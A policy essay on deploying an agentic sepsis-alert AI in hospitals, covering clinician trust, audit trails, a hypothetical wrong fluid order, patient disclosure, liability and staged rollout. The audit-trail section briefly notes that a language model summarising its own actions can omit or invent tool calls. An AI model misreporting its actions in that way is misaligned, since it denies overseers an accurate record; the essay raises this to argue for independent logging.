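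The study is therefore evidence that physicians can often pick the best of several answers. A doctor reviewing a single draft order has a harder job, because she must decide whether to reject the only answer she has. The agentic model was also more accurate (35% compared with 22%), so the physicians may have preferred it for its better answers rather than its visible tools. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without the tool log.

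The log is worth having as a record even if it doesn't increase trust. Yan and colleagues used a 2025 model because the interfaces of newer models hide their tool calls from users. A vendor whose own software runs the agent's searches can record them even if the model's maker doesn't display them, so hospitals should require this in the contract.

### Whether explanations help staff reject wrong advice

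A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, described in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can lower it or make no difference. Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In Choudhury and colleagues' study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

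In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in written cases with AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

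University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* also reports that predictions from deliberately biased models made clinicians much less accurate. Explanations showed that these models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In principle, this should have warned clinicians that something was wrong, but it did not help them recover their accuracy. Jabbour thought that developers needed to find explanations that clinicians could understand.

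Written explanations have not stopped people from following wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But participants still followed most of the wrong advice, rejecting it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

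Explanations may also do little to improve clinicians' accuracy beyond what the AI's prediction alone achieves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Maps of the image areas that influenced the model brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

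Experience probably helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give AI advice without making them better at judging whether the advice is correct. But it also cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A newly qualified nurse falls somewhere between those groups, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an explanation that works for consultants will protect her patients.

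#### More information can be worse

The experiment closest to the ward agent's fluid orders varied how the software presented its advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians each worked through up to six difficult sepsis cases, choosing fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Each physician saw one kind of advice, with one case without advice for comparison. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment.

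| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected lists of options to leave physicians more room to think. No format was significantly better than no advice, so this is not evidence that the software improved care. The difference between formats does suggest that giving a doctor more to read can distract her from the patient. Some physicians also complained about receiving opposing options with similar confidence.

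When physicians received a single poor recommendation, they tended to choose something close to it, such as a little less fluid, and those adjusted choices were often better than the recommendation. The approval screen on a ward should therefore make editing a draft as easy as accepting it. But physicians given a single recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided colleagues did, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

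The software's average accuracy was also misleading. In records from 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better than what the original clinicians had done, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, including patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. An alert that quotes the agent's overall accuracy could therefore falsely reassure doctors in the cases where they have most reason to doubt the agent.

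A hospital can test explanations the same way it tests reviewers, by planting errors and comparing how often reviewers catch them with and without each kind of explanation. The test should include an alert that shows the evidence against the order and which data are missing. None of these experiments tested that design, but unlike a longer argument for the agent's advice, it gives the reviewer a specific reason to disagree.

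### What the audit trail has to contain

An audit trail should let people who weren't there when the agent acted reconstruct its decision. European law will require the ward agent to log events automatically, but a list of events may not be enough. Charts change as laboratories correct results and nurses add late notes, so the log has to preserve the values the agent received at the time, not just a link to the current chart.

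The agent also needs its own account in the record system. If it orders a test through a nurse's login, the record will show that she ordered it, and nobody will be able to tell her orders from the agent's.

The log should record which versions of the model and the prompt were in use. The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the vendor or hospital gives to a language model, and changing one sentence of it can affect every later decision without any visible change on the ward. If false alerts double on a Tuesday, investigators can find the cause much faster when the log shows that a new prompt went live on Monday night.

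Hospitals can keep these records in an existing format, FHIR, which is a widely used standard for exchanging health data. Its Provenance record type describes who or what created a piece of data, when, on whose behalf and from which sources. Another type, AuditEvent, covers events such as someone opening or changing a record. Both can name a device as the one that acted, but they have no dedicated place for a prompt version or a local safety rule, so the hospital and its vendor need to agree where to put them.

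Ordinary software should log the agent's actions as they happen, because a language model that summarises its own actions can leave out a search or describe one it never ran. The agent's user account should also lack permission to change or delete log entries.

The log also has to cover the times when the agent raises no alarm. An agent that checks 500 patients every 15 minutes makes 48,000 checks a day, and storing everything it read each time may be impractical. A short entry for each check with the time, risk score, alarm threshold and agent version would still show whether the agent misjudged a patient or never received her readings.

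### Reconstructing a wrong fluid order

Suppose a woman on the ward has dialysis three times a week at an outside clinic. The hospital lets the agent draft fluid orders for a doctor to approve, but not for dialysis patients. Overnight her temperature rises, her blood pressure falls, and a nurse notes redness around a catheter. At 03:12 the agent sends this alert to the doctor on call:

> The patient in bed 14 may have sepsis. The agent has drafted an order for 500 ml of intravenous fluid over 30 minutes, which won't be placed unless you accept it. It based this advice on a fall in blood pressure from 118/70 at 23:00 to 88/50 at 03:05, a temperature of 38.6°C at 03:05, a lactate of 3.1 mmol/l at 02:50, and a nurse's note at 02:20 of "redness around catheter". Dialysis, kidney failure or heart failure would change the advice, but the agent found none of these. You can accept, edit, postpone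 or reject the order. If you don't respond, the agent will page a second doctor at 03:17.

The doctor accepts, and a nurse starts the fluid at 03:20. Fifteen minutes later the patient is struggling to breathe. The nurse stops the infusion after about 250 ml. The log contains this entry:

| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ward sepsis agent, own account | A person did not write the draft |
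| Data seen | Vital signs since 23:00; lactate at 02:50; creatinine 690 µmol/l at 21:40; nursing notes from the last 72 hours; diagnosis list | What the agent had available |
| Data not found | No dialysis entry in the diagnosis list | What it looked for and missed |
| Versions | Model 4.2, prompt 17 | Which software to test again |
| Rule applied | Draft fluids if systolic pressure is below 90 and the diagnosis list has no dialysis entry | Why the hospital's limit did not block the draft |
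| Action | Drafted 500 ml at 03:12:04 | What the agent did |
| Notice given | Paged the on-call doctor at 03:12:05; she opened the alert at 03:14:10 | Who knew, and when |
| Human response | Accepted without edits at 03:14:19 | Who approved the order |
| Linked events | Infusion started at 03:20, stopped at 03:35; repeat lactate due at 05:00 | What staff still have to reverse or review |

Every reading in the alert was correct, so checking its citations would not have exposed the error. The problem was the phrase "none found". The agent had searched the diagnosis list, which nobody had updated since the patient began dialysis elsewhere, and the rule treated a missing entry as a "no". The doctor could easily read the phrase the same way and conclude that the patient was not on dialysis.

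The agent also had two clues: a creatinine level of 690 µmol/l, several times the normal level, and redness around the patient's dialysis catheter. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The log shows that the agent received both facts, but it can't show how they affected the model's output.

Investigators can learn more by running the stored data through the same versions again with one change. If they add a dialysis entry and the agent no longer drafts fluids, the missing entry was enough to explain the draft. Language models can respond differently to identical data, so investigators should repeat each run, perhaps 20 times. This works only if the vendor keeps old versions available. The model's own explanation of the mistake would be much weaker evidence, because the model could produce a plausible explanation whether or not it was true.

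The doctor accepted the draft nine seconds after opening it. This suggests she didn't check the chart, but she might have read the chart before she opened the alert. The hospital should ask her before drawing a conclusion from the timestamp.

The reconstruction points to faults that telling doctors to be more careful would not fix. The rule should treat a missing dialysis entry as unknown and make the agent ask a question instead of drafting an order. A very high creatinine should also block the draft. The alert should read "Dialysis status not recorded: check before giving fluids".

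### What patients should know

Patients want to know that an agent is involved, but don't necessarily want every detail. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine sites of a US hospital network. On a five-point scale, support for informing all patients about AI in their care averaged 4.48. Participants were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33) and strongly opposed giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38).

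Patients wanted their clinician to explain the information early, before a moment of stress or urgency. This is important for sepsis, which can leave a patient too confused to take in an explanation. The ward should tell patients on admission, in writing and in conversation.

Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication. Disclosure means the hospital informs patients, who don't have to do anything. Assent means patients agree after a simple notice. Informed consent requires a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. The level depends on risk, reliability and how autonomously the system works. It also rises when automation bias makes human review nominal, so a ward where doctors accept nearly every draft would need a higher level than one where they catch most errors.

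Disclosure seems enough for the ward agent's messages to nurses. The framework could require consent when the agent orders a lactate test itself, because that action is autonomous. But Stein and colleagues also allow assent for highly reliable systems, and assent on admission is reasonable for a routine blood test that the patient can still refuse. An agent that started fluids by itself would clearly need informed consent.

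The researchers, not the participants, proposed the levels. Almost all the participants were white, most had a university degree, and their council work had already given them an interest in how hospitals communicate. Patients with less reason to trust a hospital might feel more strongly about opting out.

Brown and Yamoah (2026) report in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that some patients already receive results from autonomous systems without knowing it. Their examples are software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and mobile chatbots in Ghana that advise people whether to seek care. They report that patients in Tanzania do not learn that software has analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. A patient who receives a false negative may go untreated and infect others.

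Brown and Yamoah did not interview patients, and part of their argument rests on published studies that don't mention disclosure. Some health workers may have explained the software without the studies reporting it. The minimum disclosure that Brown and Yamoah propose is still sensible. Patients should hear, in their own language, that a computer system analysed their data, that it relies on patterns learned from data and not on a clinician's judgement, and that they can ask for a person to review the result. Offering a review is of little use unless the clinic has someone available to do it.

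On the ward, a nurse could say, "A computer program checks your readings, test results and notes for signs of serious infection. It learned from other patients' records and can be wrong. It can order one blood test by itself, which you can refuse. A doctor decides on treatment, and you can ask for a person to check anything the program suggests."

Stein and colleagues argue that clinicians don't need to tell patients each time they disagree with the software, because judging its advice is part of their job. That argument doesn't cover an error that reaches the patient. The woman who received the wrong fluids should learn that the agent drafted the order, that a doctor approved it, and that neither had a record of her dialysis.

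## Assigning accountability for what the agent does

The log of the wrong fluid order records who did what, but it doesn't establish who should be accountable for the patient's injury. People can be accountable in four ways, each with its own test.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Professional discipline is about whether a clinician is fit to practise, and a licensing board can suspend her even if nobody sues. An employer is responsible for giving staff tested equipment, workable rules and enough time, and can discipline or dismiss them. Legal liability is mostly about who pays, and a court can make a hospital pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

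The four can give different results for the same event. For example, a nurse may lose her job even if nobody blames her, and a vendor may pay nothing when its software was clearly at fault.

The agent itself cannot be held accountable, because it has no money to compensate anyone and no licence to lose. The AMA wants agents to remain unlicensed, according to its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Some person or organisation therefore has to answer for what the agent does.

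### Why blame falls on the nearest clinician

Many people shape an order from a sepsis agent. A developer trained the model, a vendor wrote the prompt, and the hospital chose the alarm threshold and let its diagnosis lists go out of date. Each had some control over the outcome, but perhaps none had enough to deserve full blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004.

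Accountability is harder to assign when agents pass work to each other. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, describe how errors compound when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If a summarising agent leaves dialysis out of a patient's history and the sepsis agent reads only the summary, both agents may have worked as designed, and each vendor can blame the other.

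When accountability is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in 2019 that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, even though a control-room light had led them to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

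Lawton and colleagues made a related argument about British medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that when a clinician accepts software's recommendation, her role can shrink to a quick check on a system she doesn't understand or control, while the law still treats the decision as hers. They add that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after harming a patient.

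The two arguments describe problems that need different remedies. If the problem is that clinicians are held liable for other people's errors, insurance or a change in the law could fix it. Neither would restore a nurse's reputation if her colleagues all believe she nearly killed someone.

#### The reply that accepting is deciding

Many clinicians reject the idea that they only absorb blame. The provider who wrote for the Advisory Board says AI can make suggestions but "the provider owns the decision". A doctor who accepts a draft could have rejected it. If she faced no consequences for accepting it, she would have less reason to read it, and the approval step would protect patients even less than it does now.

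In *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) uses the term "soft delegation" for the way software steers a clinician's attention and narrows her options before she decides anything. Time pressure can then make agreeing with the software the easiest course.

Medicine already has a reasonable way to assign accountability when clinicians rely on others' work. A doctor who treats a patient based on a wrong potassium result is not usually at fault, because she can't rerun the laboratory's test, but she may be if the result made no sense for that patient. By the same standard, a clinician should be accountable for accepting an agent's draft to the extent that she had the time, information and authority to reject it.

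The person who accepted the fluid order therefore bears some responsibility. The creatinine result was in the chart, and she could have asked the patient about dialysis. But the experiments on human review suggest that many of her colleagues would have accepted the same draft, so it is hard to call her unusually careless.

### What the law does now

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that a clinician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and injured her as a result. Courts apply this test whether or not the clinician used AI, so whether the clinician followed or rejected the software's advice does not by itself determine negligence.

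Hospitals are usually legally responsible for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability). They can also be negligent themselves, for example by switching on equipment they haven't tested. The hospital's own negligence matters more when the agent acts alone, because there may be no clinician's decision for the patient to challenge.

Suing the vendor is harder. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Vendors can also argue that a clinician stood between their software and the patient and should have caught the error. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval, but usually not over devices the agency cleared by the more common route.

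A vendor's contract can affect whether it is liable for harm. In Alabama, a family sued over a death after a clinic had used a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospital staff tend to find such a clause reassuring because it keeps a person in charge, but it can also shift the vendor's share of the blame onto that person. This defence ought to be weaker for an agent that starts treatment by itself, because no doctor made the decision that the clause assigns to doctors.

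That is one case in one state. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. He was describing AI in general, so it would be risky for a hospital to count on the same result in a malpractice case.

FDA clearance doesn't settle who is accountable either, because, as the Digital Medicine Society points out, oversight of AI tools and clinical accountability for using them come under different frameworks. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors.

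#### The European Union's new product liability law

The EU has gone further on claims against vendors. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective agent must prove that the agent was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Older agents stay under the 1985 rules, which were much less clear about software.

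Several of its provisions bear directly on a ward agent:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. A vendor that can't produce its logs would be in a weak position.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury, provided the patient shows that it is likely.
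- The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient because somebody else, such as a nurse, also made a mistake. It can still try to recover money from the hospital afterwards.
- A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a clause like the one in Alabama would not defeat her claim.

The third provision weakens the liability sink, since a careless approval no longer releases the vendor from liability to the patient. But hospitals can take on a manufacturer's duties. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also count as its manufacturer. A hospital that built its own agent, or connected a vendor's alert to automatic fluid delivery, should ask a lawyer whether it would be treated as the manufacturer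 in a claim.

The directive doesn't cover a clinician's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial in the United States, and lawyers settle others based partly on how they expect a jury to decide. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

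In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

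For dialysis patients, the legally safer choice may differ from the medically safer one. Early fluids are standard care for many patients with suspected sepsis, so a doctor who accepts the agent's draft looks conventional, while one who rejects it has to explain why.

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and varied whether AI had found the abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the software was wrong tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

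The Jordanian cardiologist therefore had reason to fear being asked why he had rejected the AI's advice. If a ward agent alerts a nurse to a patient and she dismisses the alert, the log will record it, and her decision will look terrible if the patient later dies of sepsis. If three of every four alerts on that ward were false, a jury should hear that too, but the hospital can only tell them if it has kept the figures.

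Neither study involved nurses, sepsis or an agent that acts by itself. Participants read short scenarios alone, without the expert witnesses, legal instructions or hours of argument of a real trial, so the studies are better evidence of people's first reactions than of the verdicts a trial would produce.

### The AMA's rule and its November policy

Under the AMA's October framework for agentic AI, as Kallur summarises it, providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm.

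These criteria are easier to apply to a specific decision, such as letting the agent draft fluid orders. The hospital that makes this decision has authority over the agent's scope. The vendor controls how the software treats a missing diagnosis, and may know from other hospitals that diagnosis lists are often incomplete. The bedside nurse has little authority or control but may be the last person able to prevent the harm. The rule does not weight the criteria, so two honest committees could assign accountability differently when, as here, one party had the knowledge and another had the last chance to act.

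On 29 October, the AMA followed this with a separate framework on liability. According to Bruce (2026), *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. The AMA says the framework is meant to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

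The AMA's House of Delegates then adopted a policy on 9 November. It commits the association to seeking laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, and that make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim reports further parts:

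- Physicians should also have protection when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product should answer for the errors it causes.

The AMA describes cases much like the wrong fluid order. In one of its examples, a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

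The mock jurors' reactions make a strong case for protecting doctors who decline AI advice, but the protection should be narrow. A law could establish that rejecting the software's advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, while still letting patients sue over poor care. Complete immunity would leave a sepsis patient's family with no claim against a doctor who ignored a correct alert and never went to the bedside.

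The other protection is harder to defend in full. Together, the two protections could leave a physician with little legal risk whether she accepts or rejects a draft, and leave a patient with only a vendor to sue, perhaps a small one. "Used as intended" would have to mean that the physician checked what a competent doctor would check.

The AMA predictably prefers that parties other than physicians be held liable. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring these systems, while the device makers' trade group opposes added monitoring duties that don't reflect a product's actual risk. In an AMA (2026) survey, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

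All of this is advocacy and does not bind courts. It also largely does not address professional discipline, since a law that shields a doctor from lawsuits would not by itself stop a medical board from acting against her. On 12 November the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum on the wider question of accountability. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities, but state boards will still decide their own cases.

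### Developers who accept liability

A few companies have agreed to take responsibility for their software's decisions. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes without a specialist reading them. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the tool's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, the company in the Utah prescription pilot, has also taken out malpractice cover for its AI, according to Politico. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should take this responsibility.

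The retina tool is unusually easy to insure because it performs one task on one kind of image, and its maker measured its error rate in a trial of 900 patients before selling it. A sepsis agent depends on each ward's records, thresholds and staff, so its vendor would be insuring against problems with these as well as faults in its own software. A vendor could reasonably accept liability for a rule that reads a missing entry as "no dialysis" but refuse liability for a creatinine result that the hospital's laboratory never sent.

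A hospital could ask the vendor for two prices, one with the vendor liable for errors in its software and one without. If the price with liability is far higher, the vendor either expects many errors or doesn't know how many to expect. Both are reasons to keep the agent limited to supervised suggestions.

### Nurses' licences and jobs

Much of the debate about liability overlooks nurses, who face different risks from physicians. Hospitals usually cover malpractice awards against the nurses they employ, so these nurses have more to fear from their licensing boards and managers.

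Nursing boards generally expect nurses to question an order that looks unsafe, whoever wrote it. This is unlikely to change when an AI agent writes the order. A hospital's malpractice insurance may not pay for a nurse's lawyer when a board investigates her, so nurses should check their coverage in advance.

A nurse's interests can also conflict with her employer's. The two are often on the same side in a lawsuit, but in an internal investigation, managers who approved a faulty rule have a reason to conclude that the nurse should have caught it.

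The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows how severely an individual clinician can be held accountable for an error, although it involved no AI. In 2017 she bypassed the usual check on an electronic medicine cabinet and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Prosecutors stressed the warnings she had missed, while her lawyers pointed to technical problems that had made such bypasses routine. The hospital dismissed her, the state nursing board revoked her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She received probation, and the hospital faced no criminal charge.

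Vaught made serious errors, and the cabinet's design does not excuse all of them. But nurses noticed that she was the one who lost her career. A nurse who expects the same treatment has good reason not to report that she accepted an agent's wrong draft, and then nobody fixes the rule that produced it.

The AMA's November policy, as reported, covers physicians. A nurse who refuses to give fluids to a dialysis patient would need the same protection at least as much, because she has less authority to refuse. A 2026 California law moves in this direction by requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools, according to KFF. The state's enforcement will determine what happens to a nurse whose employer breaks that rule.

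The grievance is also partly financial. The AMA has proposed a billing framework that would let hospitals charge for some outputs that an algorithm generates without a physician. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that nursing groups object because bedside nurses still can't bill for their own work. If a hospital earns money from an agent's output while a nurse has to catch its mistakes without extra time or pay, it is fair to expect the hospital to answer for most of those mistakes.

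Before launch, a hospital can reduce these risks by adopting a just culture, in which managers support someone who made an honest mistake, coach someone who took a risky shortcut, and discipline only reckless conduct. If most staff on the ward accept drafts in a few seconds, the hospital should treat that as a fault in the workload or the design. Someone who had no part in approving the agent should lead the investigation, and the nurse should see the log entries about her before anyone interviews her.

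### The wrong fluid order, twice

Suppose the same patient receives the same wrong fluids in two hospitals. In both, the agent again misses that she is on dialysis because her diagnosis list is outdated. The vendor knew from earlier customers that such lists are often incomplete. Neither hospital tested the rule on dialysis patients before switching it on. She gets 250 ml, struggles to breathe, spends two days in intensive care and recovers.

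In the first hospital, a standing order lets nurses accept the agent's draft fluid orders. A nurse with six patients accepts this one without opening the chart and hangs the bag.

In the second case, the hospital has connected the agent to its infusion pumps. The patient already has a slow drip. At 03:12 the agent speeds it up and messages the nurse, who is helping another patient. She reads the message at 03:27 and stops the pump.

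The law or a contract can make the clinician, the hospital or the developer liable, or divide liability according to the control each has, as the AMA proposes. Another option is to pay the patient from a fund regardless of fault. New Zealand's public accident scheme works in a similar way. It compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation.

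| Who answers | The nurse accepts the draft | The agent starts the fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The nurse, for accepting without checking, though her employer usually pays | Nobody made the decision; blame may drift to the nurse who read the message late, or to a doctor who never knew |
| Hospital | The hospital, for the nurse's mistake and for its own untested rule | The hospital, for letting an untested agent control a pump |
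| Developer | The vendor, for a rule that treats missing information as "no", though it will argue that the nurse should have caught the error | The vendor, with no approval to point to, though it may argue that the hospital connected the pumps against its instructions |
| Shared by control | Mostly the hospital and the vendor, with a small share for the nurse | The hospital and the vendor; the nurse answers only for what she did after the message reached her |
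| No-fault fund | The fund pays the patient | The fund pays the patient |

Holding the clinician accountable is simple and gives her a reason to check. But it leaves the rule unchanged, so the next nurse will run into the same problem, and it does not work at all in the second hospital. Holding only clinicians liable would also reward a hospital for removing the approval step, since no clinician would then be liable.

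The best argument for making the developer pay for injuries is that only the developer can fix the rule for every customer at once. But it can't update a ward's diagnosis lists, and if it had to pay for every injury, it might refuse to sell to the hospitals with the worst records, whose patients may need the agent most.

Sharing liability according to control fits the facts best, but the patient may have to sue two organisations and wait while their experts argue. A compensation fund would avoid this. If agents place 20,000 orders a year and cause four injuries costing $100,000 each, a levy of $20 an order would cover them. But careless vendors may pay no more than careful ones, so to keep any pressure on vendors, the levy would have to be higher for those whose agents cause more harm.

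Apart from a compensation fund, the simplest arrangement for the patient is for the hospital to pay her in full and then recover the vendor's share. She knows which hospital treated her, and the hospital chose the agent, set its permitted scope and can negotiate the contract. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, so this works best where the law limits how much liability vendors can shift to their customers.

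The contract can change who pays for an injury. Suppose the first patient's injury costs $400,000, and a court assigns 10% to the nurse, 50% to the hospital and 40% to the vendor. The hospital covers its nurse, so it pays $240,000 and the vendor pays $160,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the vendor, it would pay the whole $400,000, and the vendor would have no financial reason to change the faulty rule it wrote.

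The other kinds of responsibility aren't divided the same way as financial liability. In the first hospital, the nursing board could fairly ask why the nurse didn't check the patient's kidney function before hanging the bag, and she should answer honestly. She bears some moral responsibility, but only a small share. In the second, a board could examine little besides her response to the message, and 15 minutes is not long on a night shift with another patient in trouble.

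The managers who approved the agent carry more of the blame in both hospitals, especially in the second, where they removed the last person who could have stopped the error before it reached the patient. Licensing boards are unlikely to summon them, because many have no clinical licence. The AMA lists executive accountability as the first foundation of its governance toolkit for health systems. A named executive should sign the permitted scope for each action the agent may take, so that the hospital can't claim after an injury that nobody decided to allow the action.

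## Trial, staged release and withdrawal of authority

A hospital that decides the ward agent should order lactate tests by itself shouldn't give it that authority on the first day. The hospital can release the agent in stages, each carrying a little more risk and providing evidence that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What the hospital measures | Who decides to move on | What sends the agent back |
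|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and simulation | Tasks completed; whether the software blocks every action outside the permitted scope | The hospital's clinical safety lead | Any forbidden action that goes through |
| Silent trial | Orders the agent would have placed, cases it missed, late or missing data | A committee of ward nurses, doctors and laboratory staff | A serious error, or accuracy far below the vendor's figure |
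| Suggestions only | The same, plus response times, checking time and the catch rate | The same committee | Drafts that nobody reads, or a catch rate below the minimum |
| Limited autonomous action | Wrong orders in a random sample, cancellations, harm, results by patient group | The committee, with a named executive's signature | Any breach of the written withdrawal criteria |
| Wider scope | The same, for each new action, ward or patient group | The committee and executive, as a new decision | Worse results in the new area, which the agent then loses |

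The vendor should supply data for these decisions but have no vote. The agent should advance to the next stage only if the committee agrees, but a single nurse in charge of a night shift should be able to move it back.

### Benchmarks and simulation

Several benchmarks test whether an agent can work inside a simulated health record. Health Agent Bench, published in June 2026, reported a best result of about 42%. On MedAgentBench, an earlier Stanford benchmark of 300 tasks, the best model completed about 70%. It did better at looking up information (85%) than at taking actions such as placing orders (54%).

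Newer models may score far higher, so a hospital should ask for results from the version it would install. But a high score wouldn't prove the agent safe on the hospital's wards. Most benchmark tasks, like those in BehaviorBench, don't test whether an agent can choose when to act. The simulated record also won't have the same gaps as the hospital's own records, such as a diagnosis list that leaves out dialysis. Even a perfect score on 300 tasks is compatible with an error rate of 1%, as explained below.

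The hospital can run a more useful simulation in a test copy of its own record system. The simulation should include the cases most likely to go wrong, such as a patient receiving only comfort care, a lactate test that a doctor sent an hour ago, two patients with the same surname, and a laboratory feed that stops at midnight.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the agent runs on live data while the hospital hides its outputs from staff and blocks its actions. Reviewers later compare what it would have done with what happened to the patients.

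*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such a trial can reveal. The team had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. It scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

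A silent trial of the ward agent would show how many orders it would place each night, how many of them would duplicate a doctor's, and whether vital signs reach the agent in time to be useful. The suggestions-only stage comes next because a silent trial can't show how nurses would respond.

The silent agent's accuracy is hard to judge because treatment can make a correct alert look false. If the agent flags a patient at 2 a.m. and a doctor independently starts antibiotics at 3 a.m., the patient may never become seriously ill. Reviewers should therefore read the chart as it stood at the time of the alert and not rely on the final diagnosis alone.

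The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent agent detects a patient in danger whom nobody is treating. The reviewer should call the ward, even though the call spoils one data point. Reviewing only the previous week's cases avoids this choice, but reviewers would then see the case too late to help the patient.

### How many cases are enough

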